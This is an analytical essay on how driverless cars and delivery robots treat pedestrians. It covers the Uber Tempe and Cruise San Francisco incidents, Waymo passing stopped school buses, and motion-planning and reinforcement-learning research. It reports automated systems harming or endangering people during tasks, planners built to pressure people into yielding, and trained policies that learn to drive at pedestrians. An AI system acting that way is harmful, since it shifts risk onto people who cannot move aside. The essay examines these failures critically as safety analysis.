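Under the Safe System approach to road design, engineers accept that people will make mistakes and that their bodies can absorb only so much force, so they aim to build roads on which an ordinary mistake doesn't kill anyone. The approach grew out of Dutch work on "sustainable safety" and Sweden's Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997. Where pedestrians and cars mix, it usually means a speed limit of 30 km/h (20 mph in Britain) and narrow lanes or raised crossings that make it awkward to go faster. Engineers try to keep pedestrians away from cars that have to go faster.

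Vision Zero also changes who has to act after a failure. Claes Tingvall, one of its architects, and Narelle Haworth wrote in 1999 that road users are responsible for following the rules. If they don't, because they lack the knowledge, willingness or *ability*, the system's designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. This resembles the order of measures in machine safety, where a warning comes last, except that here the duty falls on a road authority.

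Sweden's road deaths fell from more than 500 in 1997 to about 210 in 2024. Helsinki, where more than half the streets have a 30 km/h limit, had no road deaths in the year to July 2025. Safer cars and better emergency medicine account for some of the Swedish decline, so it isn't a clean test of the policy. Lower limits also slow journeys, which was the main reason nearly half a million people signed a petition against Wales's 20 mph default limit in built-up areas, introduced in 2023.

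The US Department of Transportation adopted the Safe System approach in 2022, but most American streets were built long before that. Driverless cars have therefore had to operate on roads where a pedestrian's mistake can easily be fatal.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The median she had come from had brick paths that looked made for walking, but also signs telling people not to cross there.

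The NTSB found that the car's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped it in less than half that distance. But the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

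The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. This is a strange gap, since people do it on almost every street. The car's predictions of Herzberg's path therefore assumed she would cross only where the law said she should.

The software predicted a collision with Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, because false alarms were causing needless hard braking. The company was counting on the safety operator to step in, but the operator had been looking at her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

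Uber had also turned off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations, which had no counterpart in the Sanchez Street case, are good evidence that the car could have avoided her without any help from her.

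The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. It also thought drugs may have impaired her perception and judgement. This changes little for a car designer, because many of the pedestrians who die on American roads are impaired.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

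On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, ran her over at about 19 mph, and stopped with her underneath.

Up to this point, a human driver might have done little better. But the car started again, pulling to the right and dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane after a minor side impact so that it wouldn't block other vehicles. Its cameras had briefly picked up the woman's legs, but the software had not kept track of her. The car stopped because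 of a mismatch in its wheel speeds.

The woman survived with serious injuries. Once she was under the car she could do nothing, and her safety depended on the software keeping track of someone it could no longer detect properly. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and reprogrammed them to stay stopped after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened again once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet could easily drive for years without encountering one, so to test for it, Cruise would have had to think of it and stage it.

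Cruise left the dragging out of its early accounts to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule means that a six-year-old getting off the bus doesn't need to spot the cars, judge their speed or hurry out of their way, because none of them should be moving.

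On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was by then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

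Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer notifies the agency of a recall. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the movements of others. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. As with Cruise, a rule meant to keep traffic flowing made the car move when people nearby needed it to stay still.

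Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and notified NHTSA of the recall on 10 December. It reported 12 citations and no collisions, and said its systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians had worked normally throughout. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying the company was proud of its record with pedestrians but should recognise "when our behavior should be better".

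Good pedestrian detection protects people, but it works less well around a bus, which can hide a child until she is in front of the car. The Waymo collision mentioned earlier illustrates the difficulty. On 23 January 2026, a student ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, and the car braked but still hit the child. The child had only minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the children, the crossing guard and the time of day.

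By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Five of these happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. It told CBS News that Waymo had refused and that there had been another citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

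On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers break this rule too. But the Waymo car had been the first vehicle to stop, and it would have been safer if it had stayed there. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, whose passengers may be even less able than other children to get out of the way.

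The NTSB later investigated another violation in Austin on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, a formal review of whether the December recall had worked. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

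Fixing one cause was not enough to make the cars stop reliably. The later incidents don't mean the update made things worse, since the period after it lasted almost a year, whereas the original fault had been on the road for about two months, and at least one of those incidents came from a person's mistake. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). This is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation.

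No child was hurt in any of the reported bus incidents, though in some of them a child or a bus driver may have seen the car coming and waited.

### Robots on the sidewalk

Delivery robots are much lighter and slower than cars, and they most often cause harm by getting in the way. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh crossed a busy intersection and found a delivery robot blocking her way onto the sidewalk. "I found myself sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green," she recalled, according to Policy Options, a Canadian public-affairs magazine. The company briefly took the robot off the streets. Some people who read her account online accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her.

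Other wheelchair users expect similar trouble. For a design study published in 2024, researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would make them compete for space on the sidewalk. The researchers also interviewed eight roboticists, some of whom described companies turning to accessibility only after something had gone wrong. They then paired people from the two groups to design a more accessible robot. The researchers held every session by video call and used pictures and a film instead of real robots. The oldest of the 15 was 52, so we can learn a good deal from the study about what younger wheelchair users want, but very little about frail older people.

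Direct observation is scarcer. Policy Options reports that over five days in 2021, researchers on the Northern Arizona University campus recorded 40 dangerous near-misses and 60 moderate-risk encounters between pedestrians and delivery robots, and judged the robots to be at fault in most cases. These counts don't give a rate without the number of ordinary encounters, and a student population will include few of the people who find robots hardest to avoid.

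In the autumn of 2021, students spent twelve hours watching Kiwibot delivery robots in San José, California. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the robots stopped and started seemingly at random, and that people walked around them or changed direction far more often than the robots moved around people. The robots had close calls with pedestrians, dogs, cyclists and cars, but no collisions. More than 80% of the 82 passers-by the students surveyed felt safe near the robots.

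Both results are plausible, since most adults can easily walk around a slow machine the size of a picnic cooler and may even enjoy it. But people helped prevent collisions by moving out of the way, as they did in the European airport. Some of the city residents the students interviewed worried about disabled people who would find a robot blocking their only route.

Two of the largest operators now promise that their robots will move out of people's way. Serve Robotics' *Accessibility* states that the company's robots recognise wheelchairs, strollers and people with mobility aids, and will yield or leave the sidewalk "rather than requiring anyone to move". Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) states that when a robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, it announces that a human operator is taking over, and the operator reverses it out of the way.

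These are good policies because they rightly make the robot responsible for yielding. But the companies are describing their own robots, and they give no figures for how often the robots succeed. A widely shared video from September 2025 shows a Serve robot in West Hollywood cutting in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping, so that the two collide. One video can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a robot can fail to yield even when its company has committed to yielding.

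These policies also share the weakness that ships' signals would have on a street, since the robot has to recognise who needs special treatment. Starship acknowledges that its robots avoid people in general but can't yet reliably identify a white cane, which they would need to do to announce themselves to a blind person. The Uber software failed in a similar way, because its prediction of where Herzberg would go depended on how it classified her.

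### Complaints in Chicago

Chicago's city council approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022, and by spring 2026 two companies, Coco Robotics and Serve, had about 100 robots there. Josh Robertson, a father of two on the North Side, thought the first one he saw looked futuristic. WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reports that he lost his enthusiasm when his family had to step out of a robot's way. He started a petition to pause the programme, and more than 3,600 residents have signed it, according to Popular Science. One alderman temporarily barred both companies from his ward.

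In March 2026, two delivery robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, crashed into glass bus shelters within two days of each other. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive said three sensors had failed at once and the glass had been hard to see. The company has since made its robots slow down near shelters. Coco blamed dull light and a remote operator who had chosen to steer through the shelter. It said this was the first incident of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, and that it had told its operators never to take that route again.

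Nobody was in the way either time. Robertson pointed out that the outcome would have been very different with a person on the other side of the glass, and he is right that someone sitting in a bus shelter has little warning and almost no room to move. Serve's and Coco's remedies are sensible because they change what the robot does without requiring anything of the person waiting for the bus.

How badly such a robot could hurt someone depends mainly on its weight and speed. Policy Options cites crash tests in which 60-kilogram robots moving at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children, whose heads and chests are at the height of the impact. Many current robots are lighter and slower, at no more than about 45 kilograms and 7 km/h. Pennsylvania's limits, however, would allow an empty robot with nearly 12 times the kinetic energy of the one in the tests, though energy is only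 a rough guide to injury. Toronto banned delivery robots from its sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, after the city's accessibility committee raised concerns about safety.

Chicago's programme will end in May 2027 unless the council renews it. In December 2025 the city added a category for robots to 311, its line for complaints and service requests, so the council should have complaints as well as crash reports to consider.

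## How robots and cars come to plan on people giving way

A robot's or car's motion planner, the software that chooses its next movements, repeats the same steps many times a second. It locates everything nearby, predicts where the people and vehicles will go over the next few seconds, and scores the machine's possible paths on some mix of safety, speed and comfort. The machine follows the best-scoring path for a fraction of a second before the planner runs again.

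Engineers can test sensing on recordings, because the software's output doesn't change what a recorded pedestrian does. Planning is harder to test. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that driving decisions depend on how other road users respond, and nobody in a recording can respond to a new decision. Every planner therefore needs some assumption about what people will do when the machine moves, and this is usually where engineers build in a reliance on people getting out of the way.

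The simplest planners assume that people won't respond to the robot at all. They forecast each person's path, treat it as fixed and look for a way through. A robot built like this doesn't need anyone to give way, but in a crowd it may not be able to move. Trautman and Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

Part of the cause is that the planner can't predict exactly where a person will be in three seconds, so it keeps the robot out of every place she might plausibly reach. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) explains that in a dense crowd these areas join up and block every route. The robot then stops, or swings back and forth between two directions.

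A robot can fail to find a way through a crowd even with a perfect forecast of where people would walk undisturbed. If it needs a gap 1 metre wide and the people walking towards it are 80 centimetres apart, the forecast will show no gap it can use. Pedestrians get through because each of them shifts a little when someone approaches, so the gap opens only after somebody has started towards it.

### Dividing the work of avoidance

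One solution is to split the work of avoiding a collision between the two parties. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg, Guy and colleagues published in 2011, each robot calculates the smallest change in the two parties' relative velocity that would prevent a collision over the next few seconds. It makes half of that change and leaves the other half to the other party.

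A robot running ORCA makes half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision and assumes the other party will make the other half. This works between two robots that both run ORCA, but a pedestrian may not make her half. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other, will meet in 2 seconds, and need 80 centimetres of sideways separation to pass. They have to move apart at 0.4 metres per second, so the robot moves sideways at 0.2. If the pedestrian is looking at her phone and walks straight on, the robot will have moved only 40 centimetres when they meet.

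In practice the robot would recalculate several times a second. Each time she hadn't moved, it would make half of the remaining adjustment, so with enough time and space it would end up making nearly the whole adjustment itself. If it detects her late or has a wall beside it, it can't make up her half.

Under ORCA, robots already take full responsibility for avoiding walls and other fixed obstacles. A designer could extend this to anyone who has fallen or isn't responding, if the software can recognize such people. Researchers later adapted ORCA to robots that, like cars, can't move directly sideways, and others use it to control simulated pedestrians. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) object in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that reciprocal methods like ORCA can't handle the randomness in how real pedestrians move.

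Trautman and Krause's solution was to forecast the movements of the people and the robot together. Their planner considers combinations of paths, one for each person and one for the robot. It assigns a higher probability to combinations in which everyone keeps to a plausible course and no two come too close to each other. It then sends the robot along its path in the most probable combination, and repeats the calculation when new sensor readings arrive.

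In the example of the 80-centimetre gap, the most probable combination may be that two people each move 10 centimetres aside and the robot passes between them. The robot then heads for a gap that doesn't exist yet, because its forecast already includes them moving aside.

In 2015, Trautman, Ma and colleagues reported on 488 robot runs through a crowded university cafeteria. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. This is good evidence that expecting cooperation can make a robot safer among people who do cooperate. But most people in a university cafeteria can step aside easily, so we can infer little from it about the risk to someone who can't.

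Vemula and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule for keeping apart with one learned from video of real pedestrians. Their model predicts how each person will walk from her likely destination and the positions of the people around her, and it was more accurate than a leading alternative over longer periods. The learned rule is more realistic, but because its data consist largely of pedestrians making room for one another, a planner that uses it will tend to forecast that the next person will make room too.

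### Cars that expect drivers to brake

A planner can also treat another person's reaction as something to use. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh and colleagues modelled the other driver as someone who chooses the best response to whatever the car does. For each possible plan, the software calculates her response and scores the result. A small change to the plan then affects the score in two ways:

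total effect = direct effect + (effect of the plan on her actions × effect of her actions on the score)

The part in brackets can make cutting in front of another driver attractive. If the model predicts that she will brake, it also predicts that the car will get ahead without a crash. The same calculation can also produce considerate behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the car edges backwards at an intersection to encourage the other driver to go first.

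In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues tested what happens when the other driver doesn't respond as predicted. On a simulated two-lane highway, an autonomous car tried to overtake a driver who kept to a steady 24 metres per second (54 mph). Its planner modelled her as knowing the car's plans for the next 2 seconds and adapting to them. At every step it predicted that she would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second, but she never did. The car had to brake abruptly to avoid hitting her.

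Another simulation ended in a collision. The researchers added the influence calculation from Sadigh's work to two planners that had already managed a difficult merge. Both cars then moved into the other driver's lane before passing her. The simulated driver did react, but she could anticipate the car's movements only half a second ahead. A planner like this can therefore cause a crash with someone who responds normally but later than the model predicts.

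Fisac and colleagues ran only a few scenarios, and in some of them the influence calculation made no difference, so the tests don't give a collision rate. Their planner also puts pressure on people. In one manoeuvre, which they call "tailgating", the car closes up behind a slower driver because the planner predicts that she will respond by changing lanes. If she stays where she is, the car changes lanes instead. Tailgating is still unpleasant and dangerous, but the plan doesn't depend on her moving.

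Later work has made the influence more deliberate. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a car that first tests how fast another driver wants to go. If she wants to go faster than a set limit, the car slows down in front of her so that she changes lanes. In one simulation this raised her speed by 20%, but it works by braking in front of someone who hasn't agreed to take part, and it slightly disturbed the traffic around them.

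### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *f*² / 2*B*

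or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the following car's speed and *t* its response time. It may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front is travelling at speed *f* and brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

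This rule assumes only that the driver in front won't reverse or brake harder than *B*, not that she will help. If her car hits a wall and stops instantly, the distance may be too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could have covered that case by making *B* infinite, which amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary, but they argue that traffic couldn't flow normally if cars did that.

Other RSS rules do assume that the other car will respond. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, the safe distance assumes that both will brake, and when two cars drift together sideways, both have to stop drifting. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks the model using formal verification, describes the cars as sharing responsibility for avoiding a head-on collision. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that the prescribed responses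 prevent collisions only if other vehicles stay within a set range of behaviour.

RSS also has a backup rule for when somebody fails to respond. The car must then plan for the other party to carry on as before, and must brake or swerve to avoid them if it can do so without causing another accident. This is close to the rule for ships, under which the vessel with priority must still act if the other doesn't give way. But the RSS rule applies only once the situation is already dangerous, and a safe way out may no longer exist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose not to require cars to drive slowly enough to guarantee a safe way out.

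They also considered a stricter principle, that a car's actions should never affect other road users. To change lanes, the car would have to wait for a gap so large that nobody needed to adjust. They rejected this as over-cautious because the car would block traffic. They wanted regulators to set the model's parameter values. IEEE 2846, a later standard, requires developers to consider many of the same assumptions.

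The formula is simpler for a person lying in the road. She isn't moving, so the last term disappears, and if the car doesn't accelerate during the delay it needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph), takes 0.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres before it starts braking and another 8.3 while braking, so it needs 13.3 metres to stop. If a parked van hides a fallen person until the car is 12 metres from her, the car hits her at 4 metres per second (9 mph). The car needed only another 1.3 metres to stop, but a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. At 8 metres per second (18 mph), it would have stopped in 9.3 metres.

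Someone on her feet might have escaped the faster car. She would come into view about 1.5 seconds before impact, and an adult already crossing at 1.2 metres per second walks 1.8 metres in that time, roughly the width of a car. The car would pass behind her or stop just short, and no collision would appear in its record. Slowing to about 9.4 metres per second would have been just enough to protect the fallen person as well, and would have added less than a second to every 100 metres.

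RSS includes a rule to be careful where visibility is limited, so a car that follows it should slow down near the van. How much the car slows depends on what the developers assume about people it can't see. If they assume that anyone who appears will keep walking, they may choose a speed too high to stop in time for someone who has fallen.

### Would pedestrians exploit cautious cars?

If cars always stop, pedestrians may learn to ignore them. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, made this argument with a version of the game of chicken, in which two players head for the same space and each hopes the other will yield. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a pedestrian weighing the risk of being hit against the nuisance of waiting. She does better by crossing if

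chance that the driver doesn't yield × cost of being hit < cost of waiting

A pedestrian's risk of being hit when she crosses in front of a human driver can be large, because the driver may be distracted or used to pedestrians waiting. If a car reliably yields, the risk is close to zero, so she crosses whenever she likes, whether or not she has priority.

Millard-Ball outlined three possible results. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping their passengers at the edge. Governments might respond with fences and fines, and hold pedestrians liable for collisions. Or people might keep driving themselves because a driverless car would take too long. Some people would not see the first as a failure, since walking would become easier and car traffic would fall.

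There is some evidence that people test these cars. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Waymo routinely met pedestrians who stepped in front of its cars, moved away and stepped back again as a prank. People may do this less as the novelty wears off. If the pranks continue, the main problem will be delay, which matters to passengers and could make a taxi service unworkable on busy streets.

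*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) models a car and a pedestrian approaching the same point on a grid. At every turn, each chooses to move one square or two. Both lose a little by slowing down and a great deal by crashing. A car that always yields may never get through a steady stream of pedestrians. In this game, the car's best strategy is to refuse to yield occasionally, which leads to a crash in a very small share of encounters. Because the threat of a crash is credible, enough pedestrians wait that the car can make progress.

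Human drivers arguably exert some pressure of this kind already, since pedestrians know that a driver may not stop. But Camara and Fox call it unethical to build a car that hits people on purpose, and point out that the law might treat a death caused this way as premeditated. They propose replacing the rare crash with milder, more frequent penalties. They mention horns and jets of water, but focus on having the car move uncomfortably close to people who push in front of it.

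The model works only if the pedestrian can respond. It gives every pedestrian the same preferences, as Camara and Fox acknowledge, and it also assumes that everyone can choose their speed. A person who has fallen can't choose hers, so a threat won't influence her. If the car carries out its threat at random, it will disproportionately hit people who can't dodge. Even the milder penalties could harm them, because driving close enough to frighten an assertive commuter may knock over someone who is unsteady on her feet.

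Camara and Fox's "trust zone" shows how much this differs between people. The zone is the range of distances at which the car can still stop but the pedestrian can't get out of the way in time on their own. The table applies it to the car in the stopping example, which needs 13.3 metres to stop. It assumes that the person has to cross the car's full width of 1.8 metres and starts moving at once.

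| Person in the car's path | Can get clear if the car is at least | Depends on the car to stop between |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.2 m/s | 15 m away | 13.3 m and 15 m |
| Walking at 0.8 m/s | 22.5 m away | 13.3 m and 22.5 m |
| Unable to move | No distance is enough | 13.3 m and any greater distance |

An adult walking at the speed British engineers use to time crossings depends on the car to avoid a collision for less than 2 metres of its approach. For someone walking at 0.8 metres per second, the average for older women in the English health survey, that stretch is more than five times as long. A designer could let a car be a little assertive at distances where everybody can get clear, but there is no such distance on a street where someone may have fallen.

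### Asking pedestrians to be considerate

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, argued for changing people's behaviour in 2018, when the self-driving company Drive.ai was about to start a service in Frisco, Texas. His wife had co-founded the company and his venture fund invested in it. In an open letter, *Self-driving cars are here*, Ng wrote that safety depends on the people around a car as well as on the car, and that it would be unwise to rely on AI alone. He acknowledged limits to the technology, including that no company had a realistic plan for reliably reading a construction worker's hand gestures.

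Drive.ai responded by running its cars only in limited areas, painting them bright orange, fitting them with panels that displayed messages to pedestrians, and teaching local people how the cars behaved. Ng also asked the community to be lawful and "considerate of self-driving cars". He told the Los Angeles Times that people had adapted to new transport before, for example by learning not to stand on railway tracks.

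Public education can help. In the same newspaper, Maya Pindeus, whose company models pedestrian behaviour, compared such lessons to the road-safety campaigns that Germany and Austria began in the 1960s. German pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, although safer cars and roads must account for much of the drop.

Brooks, a roboticist, replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that the promise had been for self-driving cars to fit into existing streets. If changing everyone's behaviour were that easy, he argued, governments could eliminate drunk driving today. He also noted that self-driving trains usually have elaborate safeguards, such as glass walls, to keep people off the tracks. The railway comparison therefore supports separating people from the machine more than training them.

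Ng's other comparison was with school buses, which drivers have learned to approach with care. But drivers adapt to the buses so that children don't have to adapt to traffic.

The history of jaywalking laws should also make us wary of "lawful" as a standard. Peter Norton, a historian quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because car makers lobbied for it in the 1920s, largely to head off strict speed limits. A pedestrian's legal duties may partly reflect what suited the industry. A pedestrian who obeys the law may also be unable to move out of the way, like the toddler who fell in the crosswalk on Sanchez Street.

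Waymo and Uber both told the newspaper that they aimed to handle the world as it is, without depending on people to change. Drive.ai closed in 2019, and Apple bought what remained. Ng's practical measures were mostly sensible, and bright paint and limited routes would help any driverless car. They become a problem only if a company uses them to justify building a car that is less able to stop.

### Planners that ask less of people

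Some researchers have tried to make influential cars more considerate. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add the inconvenience a car causes another driver to the costs its planner tries to minimise:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ × inconvenience

Inconvenience is how much worse off the other driver is than she would be under some alternative. It can't fall below zero, so the car gets no bonus for leaving her better off. The designer chooses λ, the weight on courtesy. In simulated lane changes, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap, and when the other driver was going fast enough, the car merged behind her instead. At an intersection, a selfish car turned left across her path and made her brake, whereas a courteous one waited for her to pass.

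The results depend on the alternative with which the robot car's behaviour is compared. Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives, in which the car isn't there, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. They tested these with a driver turning right into the path of an oncoming robot car. Under the first two, the robot slowed down to let her go. Under the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so the robot counted no inconvenience and went first. Bystanders, if given a say, would probably not pick the third, since it takes the car's existing behaviour as the standard.

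A courteous planner still relies on people's reactions, because it assumes that the other driver will respond in the best way available to her. If it predicts that a cyclist will brake gently and lose two seconds, it counts two seconds of inconvenience. But if the cyclist hasn't seen the car, they could collide. Raising λ would give the two seconds more weight and lead the car to leave larger gaps, which would offer her some protection, but it wouldn't correct the prediction. In 2019 Schwarting and colleagues developed a related idea. They estimated how selfish or cooperative a driver is from her movements, which improved their predictions of what she would do next.

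Another approach is to trust the forecast less. Fisac and colleagues' planner uses a model in which people usually, but not always, choose what is best for them:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of that action to the person)

The higher β is, the more the planner relies on the model. Suppose a driver can only give way or carry on, and giving way is worth 2 points more to her. The planner calculates an 88% chance that she gives way if β is 1, 65% if it is 0.3, and 50% if it is zero. In the simulated overtaking test, the car overtook with β at 1 but stayed behind the other driver when the researchers set β below 0.3.

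Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the robot adjust β as it went along. When a person does something unlikely under the model, β falls, the forecast spreads out and the robot keeps further away. They demonstrated this with a small drone flying near a walking person, and the group later extended it to several robots and several people. This helps when a pedestrian ignores the robot for a few seconds, but it can't help much when someone appears from behind a van 12 metres away, because the robot has no earlier behaviour to learn from. Even a β of zero only makes giving way and carrying on equally likely, so a cautious designer would also need to check that the car can stop if the pedestrian doesn't give way.

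A third group has tried to prevent freezing without relying on people to cooperate. In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a robot identifies the pedestrians converging on it and predicts where they will be shortly. It draws a boundary around those positions and turns away early, by as small an angle as possible, often passing behind the nearest person.

In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 metres away and stopped in front of it. The robot never froze when using Frozone, but froze every time with three other methods. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, a robot using Frozone reached its destination without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best of the other methods. The improvement is substantial, but Frozone still needs a lot of work before robots can use it around patients in a hospital corridor.

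In crowds of up to about one person per square metre, Frozone doesn't assume that people will cooperate. In denser crowds it switches to a learned collision-avoidance policy, and Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that they can't eliminate freezing unless people cooperate. If a delivery robot still freezes, the result may only be a late meal, as long as the robot isn't blocking the only ramp someone can use. When the researchers tested the method on two real robots among real pedestrians, they found navigation easier than in simulation because people generally helped to avoid collisions.

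## Training robots among people who do not react

Engineers can let a robot learn to cross a crowd by trial and error instead of writing a planner by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for them and gradually adjusts its behaviour to score higher. It ends up with a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The robot may hit people thousands of times while it is learning, so it has to train in a simulated crowd, and what it learns depends on how the simulated people behave.

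### How a robot learns to push through

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simulator that many later researchers have used. The simulated people start on a circle 8 metres across and walk to the opposite side. They steer by ORCA, a rule under which each party makes half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. The robot first copied 3,000 demonstration runs and then practised on 10,000 runs of its own. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 0.25 for hitting someone, and lost a little for passing within 20 centimetres of anyone. For a robot that prefers to travel at 1 metre per second, points lost about 10% of their value for each second they were delayed.

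Suppose such a robot can go straight through a group and arrive in 8 seconds, or go around it and arrive in 10. Let *p* be the chance that going straight through ends in a collision halfway across. Ignoring the penalty for close passes, the two routes are worth

straight through: 0.43 × (1 − *p*) − 0.16 × *p*

around: 0.35

Going straight through scores better than going around whenever *p*, the chance of a collision, is below about 14%. If the simulated people nearly always step aside, *p* stays close to zero and the robot learns to drive at them. It learns to go around people who never step aside, because *p* might then be 50%. A larger penalty for collisions would lower the 14% threshold, but no penalty can discourage driving at people if doing so never causes a collision in training.

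### Making the robot invisible

Chen and colleagues also ran their simulator in an "invisible" setting, in which people avoid one another but move as if the robot weren't there. They did this to get a clean test of how well a robot reads a crowd, though they regarded the visible setting as more realistic. A robot running ORCA had no collisions in 500 visible runs but collided in 57% of the invisible ones, because it made only half of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision and nobody made the other half. The robot also had an extra 10 centimetres of margin in the visible runs, so the comparison isn't quite even. The best policy that Chen and colleagues trained had no collisions in either setting.

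Other researchers now use the invisible setting, where people don't react to the robot, in training to keep robots from becoming pushy. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) and Li and Garcke's *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) both give this reason. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls the same idea "ghost mode". Its robot trained in this mode, but the researchers let people react to it during the evaluation, so the evaluation can't show whether the robot copes with people who don't react.

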